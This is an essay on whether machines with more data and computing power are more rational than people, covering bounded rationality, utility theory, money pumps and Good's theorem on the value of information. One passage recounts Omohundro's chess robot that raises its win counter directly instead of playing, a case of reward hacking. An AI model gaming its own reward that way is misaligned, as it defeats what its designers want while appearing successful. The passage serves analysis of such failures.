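# Rationality in artificial agents: whether more information and computation make a machine more rational than a person

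## The claim that machines with more resources are more rational

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a shopper, a firm or a chess program. Writers in both fields often call an agent rational when it maximises its utility, which roughly means picking the action that best serves its goals. A machine can store more facts than a person and calculate faster, so this definition may seem to imply that the machine is, or could become, more rational than the person.

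Edward Tsang (2008) argued in *Computational Intelligence Determines Effective Rationality* that, everything else being equal, an agent's computational power determines its "effective rationality". Tshilidzi Marwala (2018) applied this principle to people and machines in *The limit of artificial intelligence*. He granted that machines can never be fully rational but concluded that they "can be more rational than humans". Marwala (2019) restated this conclusion more strongly in *Relative rationality*, writing that intelligent machines are more rational than humans.

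### Utility and perfect rationality

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and someone has to decide what counts as better. Marwala (2017), in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a traveller who wants to get from Johannesburg to New York as fast as possible, and sets the utility of each route at one divided by its travel time in hours. The direct flight takes 18 hours and scores 0.056, the route through London takes 24 and scores 0.042, and the route through Dubai takes 36 and scores 0.028. A traveller who cared mostly about the fare would need a different utility function and might rank the routes differently.

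Outcomes usually depend on chance as well as on the choice, so the agent has to weigh them by their probabilities. The expected utility of an act $a$ is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by how likely it is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a convenient example, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the expected utility falls to zero, so an agent who wants money should prefer the even gamble.

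A perfectly rational agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility given its evidence. This definition leaves out the time and computation needed to work out which act that is. Some economists assume even more, imagining an "economic man" with complete information about his options and perfect foresight of what follows from each.

### Simon's objection

The economist Herbert Simon thought that no real decision-maker could meet this standard. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he proposed replacing it with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. He later called this bounded rationality.

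Simon's reasons came partly from watching people at work. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two agencies kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook solution was to shift money until the last dollar did as much good on one side as on the other. The managers could not do this because nobody could measure what an extra dollar bought on either side. They did not even agree on what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children play with adult help.

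Perfect rationality requires an agent to know every alternative, be able to compute what each will lead to, and compare results as different as tidy lawns and supervised games on one consistent scale. Even when the scale is clear, the computation can be infeasible. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. He cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning position and working towards it.

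This is an instance of what Simon called satisficing, which means searching until you find an option that meets your aspiration level and then stopping. His other example is a house sale. The owner regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. Because offers arrive one at a time and a better one may never come, accepting $16,000 can be reasonable even though someone else might have paid $25,000.

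Simon showed that the owner could work out the best price to hold out for if she knew the probabilities of all future offers. The right acceptance price today equals the sale price she can expect if the house does not sell today. Suppose she can always get $14,000 on the last day, and on the day before she will receive an offer of either $12,000 or $18,000, with equal chances. She would take the $18,000 but refuse the $12,000, so she can expect ½ × 18,000 + ½ × 14,000 = $16,000. Two days before the last day, she should therefore refuse anything below $16,000. Real sellers rarely know these probabilities. They start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, which Simon thought "good enough" for a wide range of practical purposes.

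Simon applied these limits to computers as well as people, writing in the lecture of the "limited computational powers of men and computers". For problems too large to solve exactly, he wanted a different standard. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he distinguished substantively rational behaviour, which suits the agent's goals in its circumstances, from procedurally rational behaviour, which results from appropriate deliberation. An agent can therefore be procedurally rational even if it misses the best answer.

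### Tsang's merchant

Tsang accepted that real agents are bounded and asked what determines the bounds. A merchant offered £10 and £20 for the same item can choose without calculating. If the choice is between £100 today and £10 a month for twelve months, he needs to do some arithmetic and know his cost of capital (what it costs him to have money tied up). If that cost is 1% a month, the instalments are worth about £113 today and he should choose them, but at 5% they are worth about £89 and he should take the £100.

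Now the merchant has to visit 100 customers and wants the cheapest itinerary that reaches them all. Each leg of the trip has a cost, and some customers are away at certain times. There are roughly $9 \times 10^{157}$ orders in which to visit them. This is a complicated version of the travelling-salesman problem, a standard problem in computer science, and for every known exact method, the worst-case computing time grows extremely fast as customers are added. Shortcuts exist, but a merchant with a fixed time for planning may still have to settle for the best itinerary he has found when the time runs out.

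How good a merchant's itinerary is depends on his computing power and the algorithms he knows. Tsang noted that one algorithm can be faster than another by several orders of magnitude, so a more powerful computer doesn't guarantee a better route. He proposed that the "level of optimality" an agent reaches defines its effective rationality. Suppose the cheapest possible itinerary costs £1,000. By this measure, a merchant who uses a computer to find a route for £1,050 is more rational than one who works by hand and finds a route for £1,300.

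But Tsang also pointed out that computation has a cost, and that a rational agent should minimise the total cost of travelling, computing and gathering knowledge. If the rival paid £400 for his computer time, he has spent £1,450 in total, which reverses the verdict unless the first merchant's labour was worth more than £150. Tsang did not discuss what to do when the two measures disagree.

Tsang's evidence came from simulated markets. In a model of card payments, agents whose strategies evolved did better than agents whose strategies stayed fixed, and in an artificial stock market, evolved trading strategies beat naive ones. These results support the modest claim that agents with better procedures earn more. They show that those agents are more rational only if rationality is measured by optimality, which Tsang acknowledged was his own definition.

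### Marwala on people and machines

Marwala gave three reasons why people are less rational than machines. People take in too little information, because human senses cannot interpret data with 10,000 variables. Their brains did not evolve to process such data. And, on his reading of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people avoid risk instead of maximising utility.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because an agent can avoid risk and still maximise expected utility. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root, so that each extra euro adds a little less than the one before. A certain €100 then has a utility of 10, while an even chance of €200 or nothing has an expected utility of about 7, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the certain €100. Kahneman and Tversky did find patterns of choice that are inconsistent with expected utility theory,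 but caution alone is not evidence that an agent fails to maximise expected utility.

Marwala argued that machines fall short in the same respects. Their data are incomplete and contain errors. They also rely on models of the world, and he cited the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong. Most practical problems resemble a landscape with many hills, where reaching one summit does not rule out a higher one elsewhere, so a machine's solution can never be confirmed as the best. Machines do have the advantage that faster computers and better methods extend the bounds on their rationality, a condition he called flexibly-bounded rationality.

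All this gives reasons to expect next year's machine to beat this year's. Comparing machines with people also requires evidence that the machine's shortfall on some task is smaller than a person's on the same task, and Marwala offered no such measurement. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, a survey of the debate, likewise observed that Marwala attempted no rigorous proof. Das found that some researchers think the bounds on people's rationality will remain, some expect AI to widen them, and others expect mainly a better understanding of them.

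### The argument in premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. To be rational is to maximise utility.
2. Rationality comes in degrees: an agent that gets closer to the maximum is more rational.
3. More information and more computation bring an agent closer to the maximum.
4. Machines have more information and more computation than people.

Therefore machines are more rational than people.

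In the earlier paper *Flexibly-bounded Rationality and Marginalization of Irrationality Theories for Decision Making*, Marwala (2013) objected to Tsang by name and insisted that rationality "cannot be quantified, it is either there or absent". He gave the example of Masindi, a young man with a heart problem who is told by an astrologer to climb a mountain. Masindi is irrational if he accepts this advice and rational if he goes to a cardiologist. If he consults both, Marwala held, he is plainly irrational, because even a little irrationality makes the whole decision irrational. Marwala later published a formula for rationality, and by 2019 he had changed his mind and reported that it can be measured.

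The later view fits better with a definition of rationality in terms of utility. Seeing only the cardiologist gets Masindi treated, seeing both gets him treated but wastes some effort, and seeing only the astrologer leaves him untreated. A utility function that includes his health and his time ranks these three choices and measures the differences between them. The all-or-nothing view also rules out comparing people with machines when neither reaches the maximum, because both are then simply irrational. A defender of the 2013 position might reply that machines are fully rational over a wider range of problems, but the width of that range is itself a matter of degree, and comparing ranges requires a way to count the problems.

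The premise that more information helps also needs qualifying. Marwala himself pointed out that adding marginally relevant variables to a model makes it needlessly complex and can make it less effective. Extra information is useful to an agent that can tell which parts of it matter.

Whether a machine has more resources than a person depends on the machine and the task. A route planner holds more road data than any taxi driver, but the driver may have noticed that the passenger looks ill. Simon remarked in 1955 that if a computer and a person took the same broad intelligence test, each would do well on the factors where the other did worst. Machines have changed greatly since then, but it is still difficult to combine uneven strengths into an overall comparison. This matters because Tsang's principle holds only when everything else is equal, and very little else is equal between a person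 and a machine.

### Capability and rationality

Two drivers cross the same city, and both want only to arrive soon. Anna has an app with live traffic, which shows one route at 30 minutes and another at 40. She takes the slower one out of habit. Ben has no app. He remembers that the ring road usually takes 45 minutes and the centre 55, so he takes the ring road and arrives after 45. Anna arrives first, but Ben made the best choice he could with the information he had, while Anna took the slower route even though her app showed one that was ten minutes faster.

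Capability is how much utility an agent achieves, regardless of the resources it uses. Anna is more capable than Ben, but Ben makes better use of the resources he has. Simon made the same distinction when he wrote that how an organism should behave rationally, given its limits, is a separate question from how to increase its capabilities. The premises about information and computation concern capability, so they yield a conclusion about rationality only if the two are the same thing. They are the same on Tsang's measure but not on Simon's.

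Simon allowed that one decision procedure can be more rational than another, but he added that showing this usually requires constructing a broader criterion that covers both. Comparing a person with a machine requires settling whose utility function to score them by, what each knew when choosing, how much computing each could do, and what resources that took. It also requires a common scale and a set of tasks to apply it to. Whoever makes the comparison also has to ask what the score leaves out, such as whether the goals were worth pursuing or whether anyone's life went better as a result.

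## Whose utility the agent is judged by

To compare a person's rationality with a machine's, we have to decide whose utility to judge them by. Writers use "utility" to mean an agent's own preferences, a measure that someone else sets, or what is objectively good. The claim that machines are more rational means something different in each case.

### Three meanings of utility

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) discusses a hospital administrator, Robert, who has to divide a limited budget among ways of saving lives. Suppose Robert can spend $100,000 on saving either eight elderly patients or two children. One child matters as much to him as five elderly patients, so he saves the children. The hospital also has a budgeting program, which picks the elderly patients because the hospital's managers grade it by the number of lives it saves.

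If utility summarises an agent's own preferences, Robert chose correctly. If one elderly patient counts as 1, the two children are worth 10 to him and the eight patients are worth 8. Economists usually use the word in this sense, and they can infer utility from choices without claiming that anyone has numbers in their head. In Yudkowsky's example, an administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, and both descriptions fit everything he does.

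If utility is a performance measure, the program did better than Robert, by eight lives to two. Russell and Subramanian (1995) take this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They define an agent as a physical thing that perceives and acts, and they judge it first by its behaviour, whether or not any thinking lies behind it. One of their examples is an automated mail-sorting facility, which can be judged by how much mail it sorts even if it has no preferences.

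If utility measures what is objectively good, the verdict depends on a theory of value. Suppose each elderly patient would live another 10 years and each child another 70. A theory that counts years of life favours Robert's choice, because the children would live another 140 years in total and the patients 80. A theory that counts every life equally favours the program's choice. Yudkowsky warns that readers often confuse expected utility with utilitarianism, the ethical view that everyone's life or happiness counts equally. Even a perfectly selfish agent can maximise expected utility.

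An agent's own utility function can differ from its designers' measure of success, even when the designers wrote both. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described a chess robot with an internal counter that records how many games it has won. If its utility function rewards a higher number on the counter, the robot does best by adding to the counter directly and never playing. It would then do about as well as possible by its own utility function, but its designers would call it a failure because they wanted it to win at chess.

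A performance measure makes it easy to rank a person against a machine, but the person may not have been trying to score well on it. On Marwala's measure of speed, a traveller to New York who flies through Dubai to see a friend gets half the score of a route planner that picks the direct flight. Calling her less rational than the planner would mean criticising her for having goals other than speed.

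If each agent is judged by its own preferences, there may be no basis for ranking one above the other. Robert took the option he valued most. If the program has any preferences, they are for saving more lives, and it took the option that saved the most, so each has a regret of zero. When two agents each fall short of their own best option, comparing the shortfalls requires a common unit, which utilities don't have.

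### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The reason lies in how the numbers arise. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility calculation. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. It uses four conditions, or axioms, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out roughly like this:

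- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The same goes for odds other than even ones.
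- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is low enough.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $X$ and $Y$, the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ exactly when

$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

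where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $X$.

Marie would most like a holiday by the sea, then one in the mountains, and least of all to stay at home. To put numbers on these preferences, we give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. We then ask her what chance of going to the sea, and otherwise staying at home, would be exactly as good as going to the mountains for certain. If she answers 70%, the mountains have a utility of 0.7.

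The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every number by 100 and add 50, home becomes 50, the mountains 120 and the sea 150. An 80% chance of the sea and a 20% chance of home is worth 0.8 on the old scale and 130 on the new one, so it beats the mountains on both. Multiplying by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change Marie's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. This is why Yudkowsky calls it meaningless to ask how much utility someone has scored by the end of their life. It is equally meaningless to say that Marie did worse than a machine because she got 0.8 units from her choices and it got 130.

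We can compare two agents by how close each came to its own best option, but the ranking depends on which bad options we count, and the agents' preferences don't settle that. Suppose a machine's options are worth 0, 8 and 10 on its scale and it takes the 8, while a person's options are worth 0, 6 and 10 on hers and she takes the 6. Going from worst to best, the machine got 80% of the way and the person 60%. Now add an option worth −30 to the person's list, which she ignores. Her choice is now 36 points above the worst option on a range of 40, so she got 90% of the way and ranks above the machine, even though neither agent chose differently.

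The theorem also leaves open what an agent should want and whether it should satisfy the axioms at all. The usual defense of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them loses something by its own standards.

### Money pumps

Clara owns a landscape painting. She prefers a portrait to the landscape, a still life to the portrait, and the landscape to the still life, and she would pay €1 to swap a painting for one she prefers. A dealer who has the other two paintings trades her the portrait for the landscape plus €1, then the still life for the portrait plus €1, and finally the landscape for the still life plus €1. Clara now has her original painting and €3 less, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call an agent in this position a money pump.

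Circular preferences can come from rules that look sensible. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She thinks a step up in rank is worth giving up $500, so she prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But a difference of $1,000 matters more to her than rank, so she prefers assistant to full. If a dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, she pays $60 for three changes and ends up in the job she started with.

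An obvious reply is that Clara should anticipate this. Suppose she knows all three of the dealer's offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. She can tell that if she accepts the still life, she will then pay to get the landscape back. She would rather have the portrait than the landscape and less money, so she stops after the first swap and the pump fails.

Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers. The dealer first asks Clara to pay €1 to keep her landscape and end the dealing. If she refuses, he offers a free swap of the landscape for the still life, and if she refuses that too, a free swap for the portrait. Clara knows she would accept the portrait at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between the still life and the portrait, and she would take the still life. At the first step, she is therefore choosing between the landscape less €1 and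 the still life. She prefers the landscape even after paying €1, so she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the landscape without paying.

Clara knew everything the dealer knew, so her loss came from her preferences, not from ignorance. Losing money to a better-informed opponent would not by itself have made her irrational. The argument also doesn't rely on an outside measure of what is good for her, because she lost money that she herself wanted to keep. It doesn't show which painting she should prefer, since any ranking that didn't run in a circle would have protected her.

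### Avoiding risk

A cautious agent can maximise expected utility, as the square-root example showed, although Marwala counted caution against people. The shape of the utility function also determines how much an agent will give up for safety. Someone with square-root utility who is offered either €30 for certain or an even chance of €0 or €100 will take the €30, because its utility is $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.48$ and the gamble's expected utility is 5. She would accept any certain sum above €25, because $\sqrt{25} = 5$.

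A trading program whose utility is the number of euros it has would take the gamble, which is worth €50 on average, and will tend to end up richer than she does. A judge who scores both by money will rank the program higher, even though each chose perfectly by its own utility function.

This defence of caution is limited because the calculation treats the €30 or €100 as all the money she has. If she has savings of €10,000 and her utility is the square root of her total wealth, the certain €30 gives her a utility of about 100.15 and the gamble an expected utility of about 100.25, so she should gamble. Someone who turns down favourable small gambles however much she has saved either has a far more sharply curved utility function or is not maximising expected utility.

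Some common choices fit no utility function. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, which Yudkowsky presents in a slightly adapted version. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of $x$, the first preference requires $0.9x < 1$, so $x$ must be below 10/9. The second requires $0.45x > 0.5$, so $x$ must be above 10/9. Caution about money therefore cannot explain both preferences.

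These two preferences together violate independence. If a coin flip pays nothing on heads and on tails offers the choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, then before the flip the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump with a switch that selects the prize and starts at the $1 million setting. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, she can now get a certain $1 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

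She might answer that she values certainty because she would feel awful if she gambled and got nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that people can value such feelings. He doubts that a minute's comfort should outweigh the chance of another $4 million, unless the extra money would improve her life less than a ninth as much as the first million would.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Even with no outside measure of utility, a machine could count as more rational than a person if it served its own preferences consistently and the person didn't. If inconsistent preferences make an agent lose resources, as in a money pump, a machine that keeps improving itself should eventually remove the inconsistencies, while people may not.

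Omohundro made the first half of this case. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste time and fuel. Competitors in a market look for such weaknesses and profit from them, and natural selection works against them in animals. But both processes remove only the weaknesses that a rival is currently exploiting. A machine that can examine and rewrite its own program could look for and remove every possible weakness, if doing so didn't take too many resources. In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions.

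Yudkowsky argued that this holds for trade-offs in general. In his example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. This is a loss however much she likes oranges, provided she wants apples at all. The only way to rule out such losses is to trade at consistent rates, and a set of consistent rates amounts to a utility function. He acknowledged in a footnote that his demonstrations were not proofs. He also accepted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but thought that a machine much cleverer than people would still look consistent to them because they could not spot its mistakes.

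Thornley objected that the theorems people cite for this conclusion don't establish it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function but doesn't involve exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bookmaker sells someone a set of bets that is certain to lose, apply to degrees of belief and put no limits on preferences. The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, under which any policy that no other policy beats outright maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But that theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

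Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make her prefer that pile. But the extra dollar probably wouldn't make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. He doesn't think rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes completeness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality" and lists work on rational but incomplete preferences going back to the 1960s.

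A money pump can exploit these gaps too. Suppose the woman has the egg and is offered the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. Then she is offered the same egg, now scratched, for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the scratched egg, so she may accept again, and she ends up with a worse version of what she had.

But her preferences don't require her to take both swaps. Thornley suggests that she never choose something worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the perfect egg, she then refuses the scratched one and keeps the album. The rule protects her from every pump of this kind, and Thornley shows that it never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Here, it could do so only if she preferred the scratched egg to the album. But she prefers the perfect egg to the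 scratched one, so by transitivity she would then prefer the perfect egg to both of the things she could get by trading it, and with foresight she would never have traded it.

Gustafsson would not accept this reply. His arguments rely on a principle he calls decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the woman has the album, the perfect egg is gone, so on this principle it should not matter that she once had it. Thornley's rule makes her choice depend on having had it. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Omohundro and Yudkowsky were predicting what machines will do. For a prediction, Thornley's reply seems stronger, because a machine can keep a record of the options it has turned down and, by its own preferences, it loses nothing by following the rule.

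A commenter beneath Thornley's article objected to its title and offered a theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between situations, and nobody can profit by leading it through a cycle of switches. If it will pay to go from the first situation to the second and from the second to the third, then it will not go from the third back to the first without being paid. The commenter noted that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it only rules out cycles and does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. By the end of the exchange they agreed on nearly everything except whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Another commenter thought that Thornley still needed to make a more convincing case against completeness itself.

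The dispute has since spread to the independence axiom. In the Allais example, a person who decides before the flip to move the switch and then leave it alone pays one penny instead of two, so the money pump fails even though her preferences violate the axiom. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. In March 2026, writers on AI safety argued over whether it makes independence optional. Critics replied that after the coin lands tails she prefers the certain million, so sticking to her plan means acting against what she wants then. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice as a way out of money pumps. His own case is incomplete, because for continuity he found only something close to a money pump.

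Even if every violation were exploitable, capable machines would not necessarily remove them all. Omohundro's proviso about expense matters here, because a weakness does no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it, and the computing time spent on removing it could go to something more useful, such as learning to detect fraud. Most swindlers lie to their victims rather than look for circular preferences to exploit. Companies also get by with circular preferences. Suppose one director ranks three sites for a factory as Leeds, York, Hull, a second ranks them York, Hull, Leeds, and a third ranks them Hull, Leeds, York. By majority vote the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull and Hull to Leeds, yet firms continue to decide by majority vote. Omohundro mentioned the size of the human self-improvement industry as a sign of how strong the drive to improve is, but *AI prediction case study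 5*, an assessment of his argument, counts the people who have no wish to improve themselves as evidence against it.

Despite these objections, a capable agent will probably remove an inconsistency if rivals really do exploit it and it is easy to remove. This is some reason to expect machines that trade or negotiate to become more consistent in those dealings. Greater consistency would not suggest that they pursue anything worthwhile, since the chess robot that only increases its counter can be perfectly consistent.

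Consistency is also hard to judge, because an observer can always explain away a violation by describing the outcomes more finely. Clara may have wanted a landscape she had just bought back, rather than one she had never sold. With enough distinctions like this, every possible series of choices maximises some utility function, so knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do. Gustafsson avoids this problem by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. To apply this rule, someone has to decide which differences an agent may reasonably care about, and that is partly a judgement about its ends.

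## Allowing for the information an agent has

Once we have settled whose utility counts, we can judge a choice by its outcome, by the facts at the time, or by the evidence the agent had. A machine often has more evidence than a person, so the standard we use affects whether the machine or the person looks more rational.

### Results, facts and evidence

Nadia repairs boilers. One has stopped working, and she knows from experience that the pump is at fault in 60% of such cases and the valve in the other 40%. She has time to replace only one part. She earns €100 if she replaces the faulty part and nothing if she doesn't. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, replacing the pump has an expected utility of 60 and replacing the valve 40. She replaces the pump, but the valve was at fault.

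Nadia did badly if we judge her by the result, because she earned nothing. She also chose wrongly on the facts, because the valve was the part to replace. These two verdicts can differ. If old boilers sometimes fail to restart even after the right repair, a mechanic who replaces the faulty valve makes the best choice on the facts but may still earn nothing. Nadia chose correctly given her evidence, because everything she knew favoured the pump.

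Most decision theory judges a choice by the evidence the agent has. One reason is that agents cannot act on facts they don't have, so "replace whichever part is faulty" is useless advice to Nadia. Another is that the best choice given the evidence may be one the agent knows is not the best given the facts. Suppose a specialist would certainly fix the boiler but would charge Nadia €30, leaving her with €70. She knows she would earn more by replacing the faulty part herself, whichever part that is. But she doesn't know which one to replace, and a certain €70 is better than an expected €60, so she should call the specialist.

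An agent can also get a worse result after learning something true. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining, which raises the average value of going out to 10, so she goes. It turns out to be windy, and she gets 6 instead of 8. Both her plan and her later choice were right on the evidence she had at the time.

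An agent can therefore be ignorant without being irrational. If a machine with a sensor inside the boiler replaces the valve and earns €100, it has achieved more than Nadia, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned better. Over many trials, luck evens out and results become evidence of how well an agent reasons. A mechanic with Nadia's knowledge who averages €45 over a thousand of these repairs is probably choosing badly.

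### What a test is worth

Now suppose Nadia has a gauge that identifies the faulty part correctly 80% of the time, whichever part it is. When it points to the pump, the probability that the pump is at fault rises from 60% to about 86%, and when it points to the valve, the valve's probability rises from 40% to about 73%. She should therefore follow the gauge, which gives her an 80% chance of earning €100. She then earns €80 a job on average, €20 more than without the gauge.

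Omar has the same gauge but follows it only half the time. Otherwise, he replaces the pump regardless of the reading, so he can expect ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = €70.

| | Expected payoff | Best possible with the same information | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia without a gauge | €60 | €60 | €0 |
| Omar, following his gauge half the time | €70 | €80 | €10 |
| Nadia with a gauge | €80 | €80 | €0 |

Like Anna with her traffic app, Omar earns more than someone who is less well equipped, but he uses his information worse.

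If the gauge costs €25 a job, Nadia would expect to earn 80 − 25 = €55, which is less than she earns without it. The gauge adds €20 to her expected earnings, so she should decline any higher price. A perfect gauge would be worth only €40 to her. A gauge that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it points to the valve, the pump is still more likely to be at fault.

Gathering information also takes time. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a procedure for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. A doctor could measure all the usual predictors instead, but the patient would wait longer for treatment.

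### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, and raises it if the agent might learn something that would change its choice. Others had reached this result earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 article by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

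The boiler example illustrates the proof. Each entry below is €100 times the probability that the gauge gives that reading and the repair succeeds.

| | Gauge points to pump | Gauge points to valve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the pump | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Replace the valve | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Without the gauge, Nadia has to pick a whole row, and the best row has an expected payoff of 60. With the gauge, she can pick the better entry in each column, for an expected payoff of 48 + 32 = 80. She could still choose the same row in both columns, so the gauge can't lower her expected payoff below 60.

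In general, let $g(a,e)$ be the contribution to expected utility from doing act $a$ when the test result is $e$:

$$g(a,e) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world. Then

$$\sum_e \max_a g(a,e) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e g(a,e)$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the test, and the right side is the value of choosing before it.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and knows that after the test it will revise its probabilities correctly and choose the best act. What it learns must be true, and exactly one of the possible results must occur. Nadia's gauge meets these conditions even when it is wrong about the fault, because what she learns is how the gauge reads. Carrying out the test must also not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry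 and lights it to check, which uses it up.

### When free information does harm

Other people may react to what an agent knows. Suppose Nadia's customers learn that she has a gauge, decide her job must be easy, and agree to pay only €70 for a successful repair. She now expects 0.8 × €70 = €56, so she would be better off without the gauge. If she could use it secretly, she would still expect €80.

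*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophical blog post, describes a choice between two boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed whether you will look out of the window before choosing. If she guessed that you would look, she put $1 in the black box. If she guessed that you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box. The other box is empty. You think each guess is equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box and can expect $1. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box. But she has already filled the boxes, and you currently think there is only a 50% chance that the black box contains the dollar, so you expect to get $0.50 if you look.

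Knowledge can also spoil an experience. In another example from the post, a reader would enjoy a crime novel but will prefer a biography if she first learns who the villain is. Defenders of the theorem can reply that the information in such cases isn't really free. The theorem then still holds, but an agent has to check information that looks free for hidden drawbacks before accepting it.

An agent that handles information badly may be better off without it. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who revises his probabilities correctly and then picks the worst act. With Nadia's gauge, he would expect only €20. Mistakes in reading information can also outweigh its benefit. A mechanic who follows the gauge expects €80 when she reads it correctly and €20 when she reads it backwards. If she misreads it more than a third of the time, she would do better to ignore it and always replace the pump.

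Some errors are harder to spot. Pettigrew imagines having a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask about it, he will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a bet that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before you ask, the bet is worth (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −⅓, so you should refuse it. If you take his answer at face value, you will give teal a probability of one half whichever answer he gives, and the bet will seem to be worth ½. You will always accept, and lose a third of a unit on average, even though he told you nothing false.

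Pettigrew uses this case to show that the theorem can fail when the possible pieces of evidence overlap, as these two do. But someone who hears the same words can do better if she takes account of how the speaker chooses them. He says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre, so she should refuse the bet when she hears that and accept it when she hears "rose or teal". She then gains a third of a unit on average.

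The theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. In the Allais example, many people would abandon the gamble if they learned the coin had landed tails, so they would rather choose before finding out, and might even pay not to know. Writers who think such preferences are irrational count this avoidance of information as a mark against them. Pettigrew notes that others hesitate to call the preferences irrational, and several theories of rational choice allow them.

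### The case for using less information

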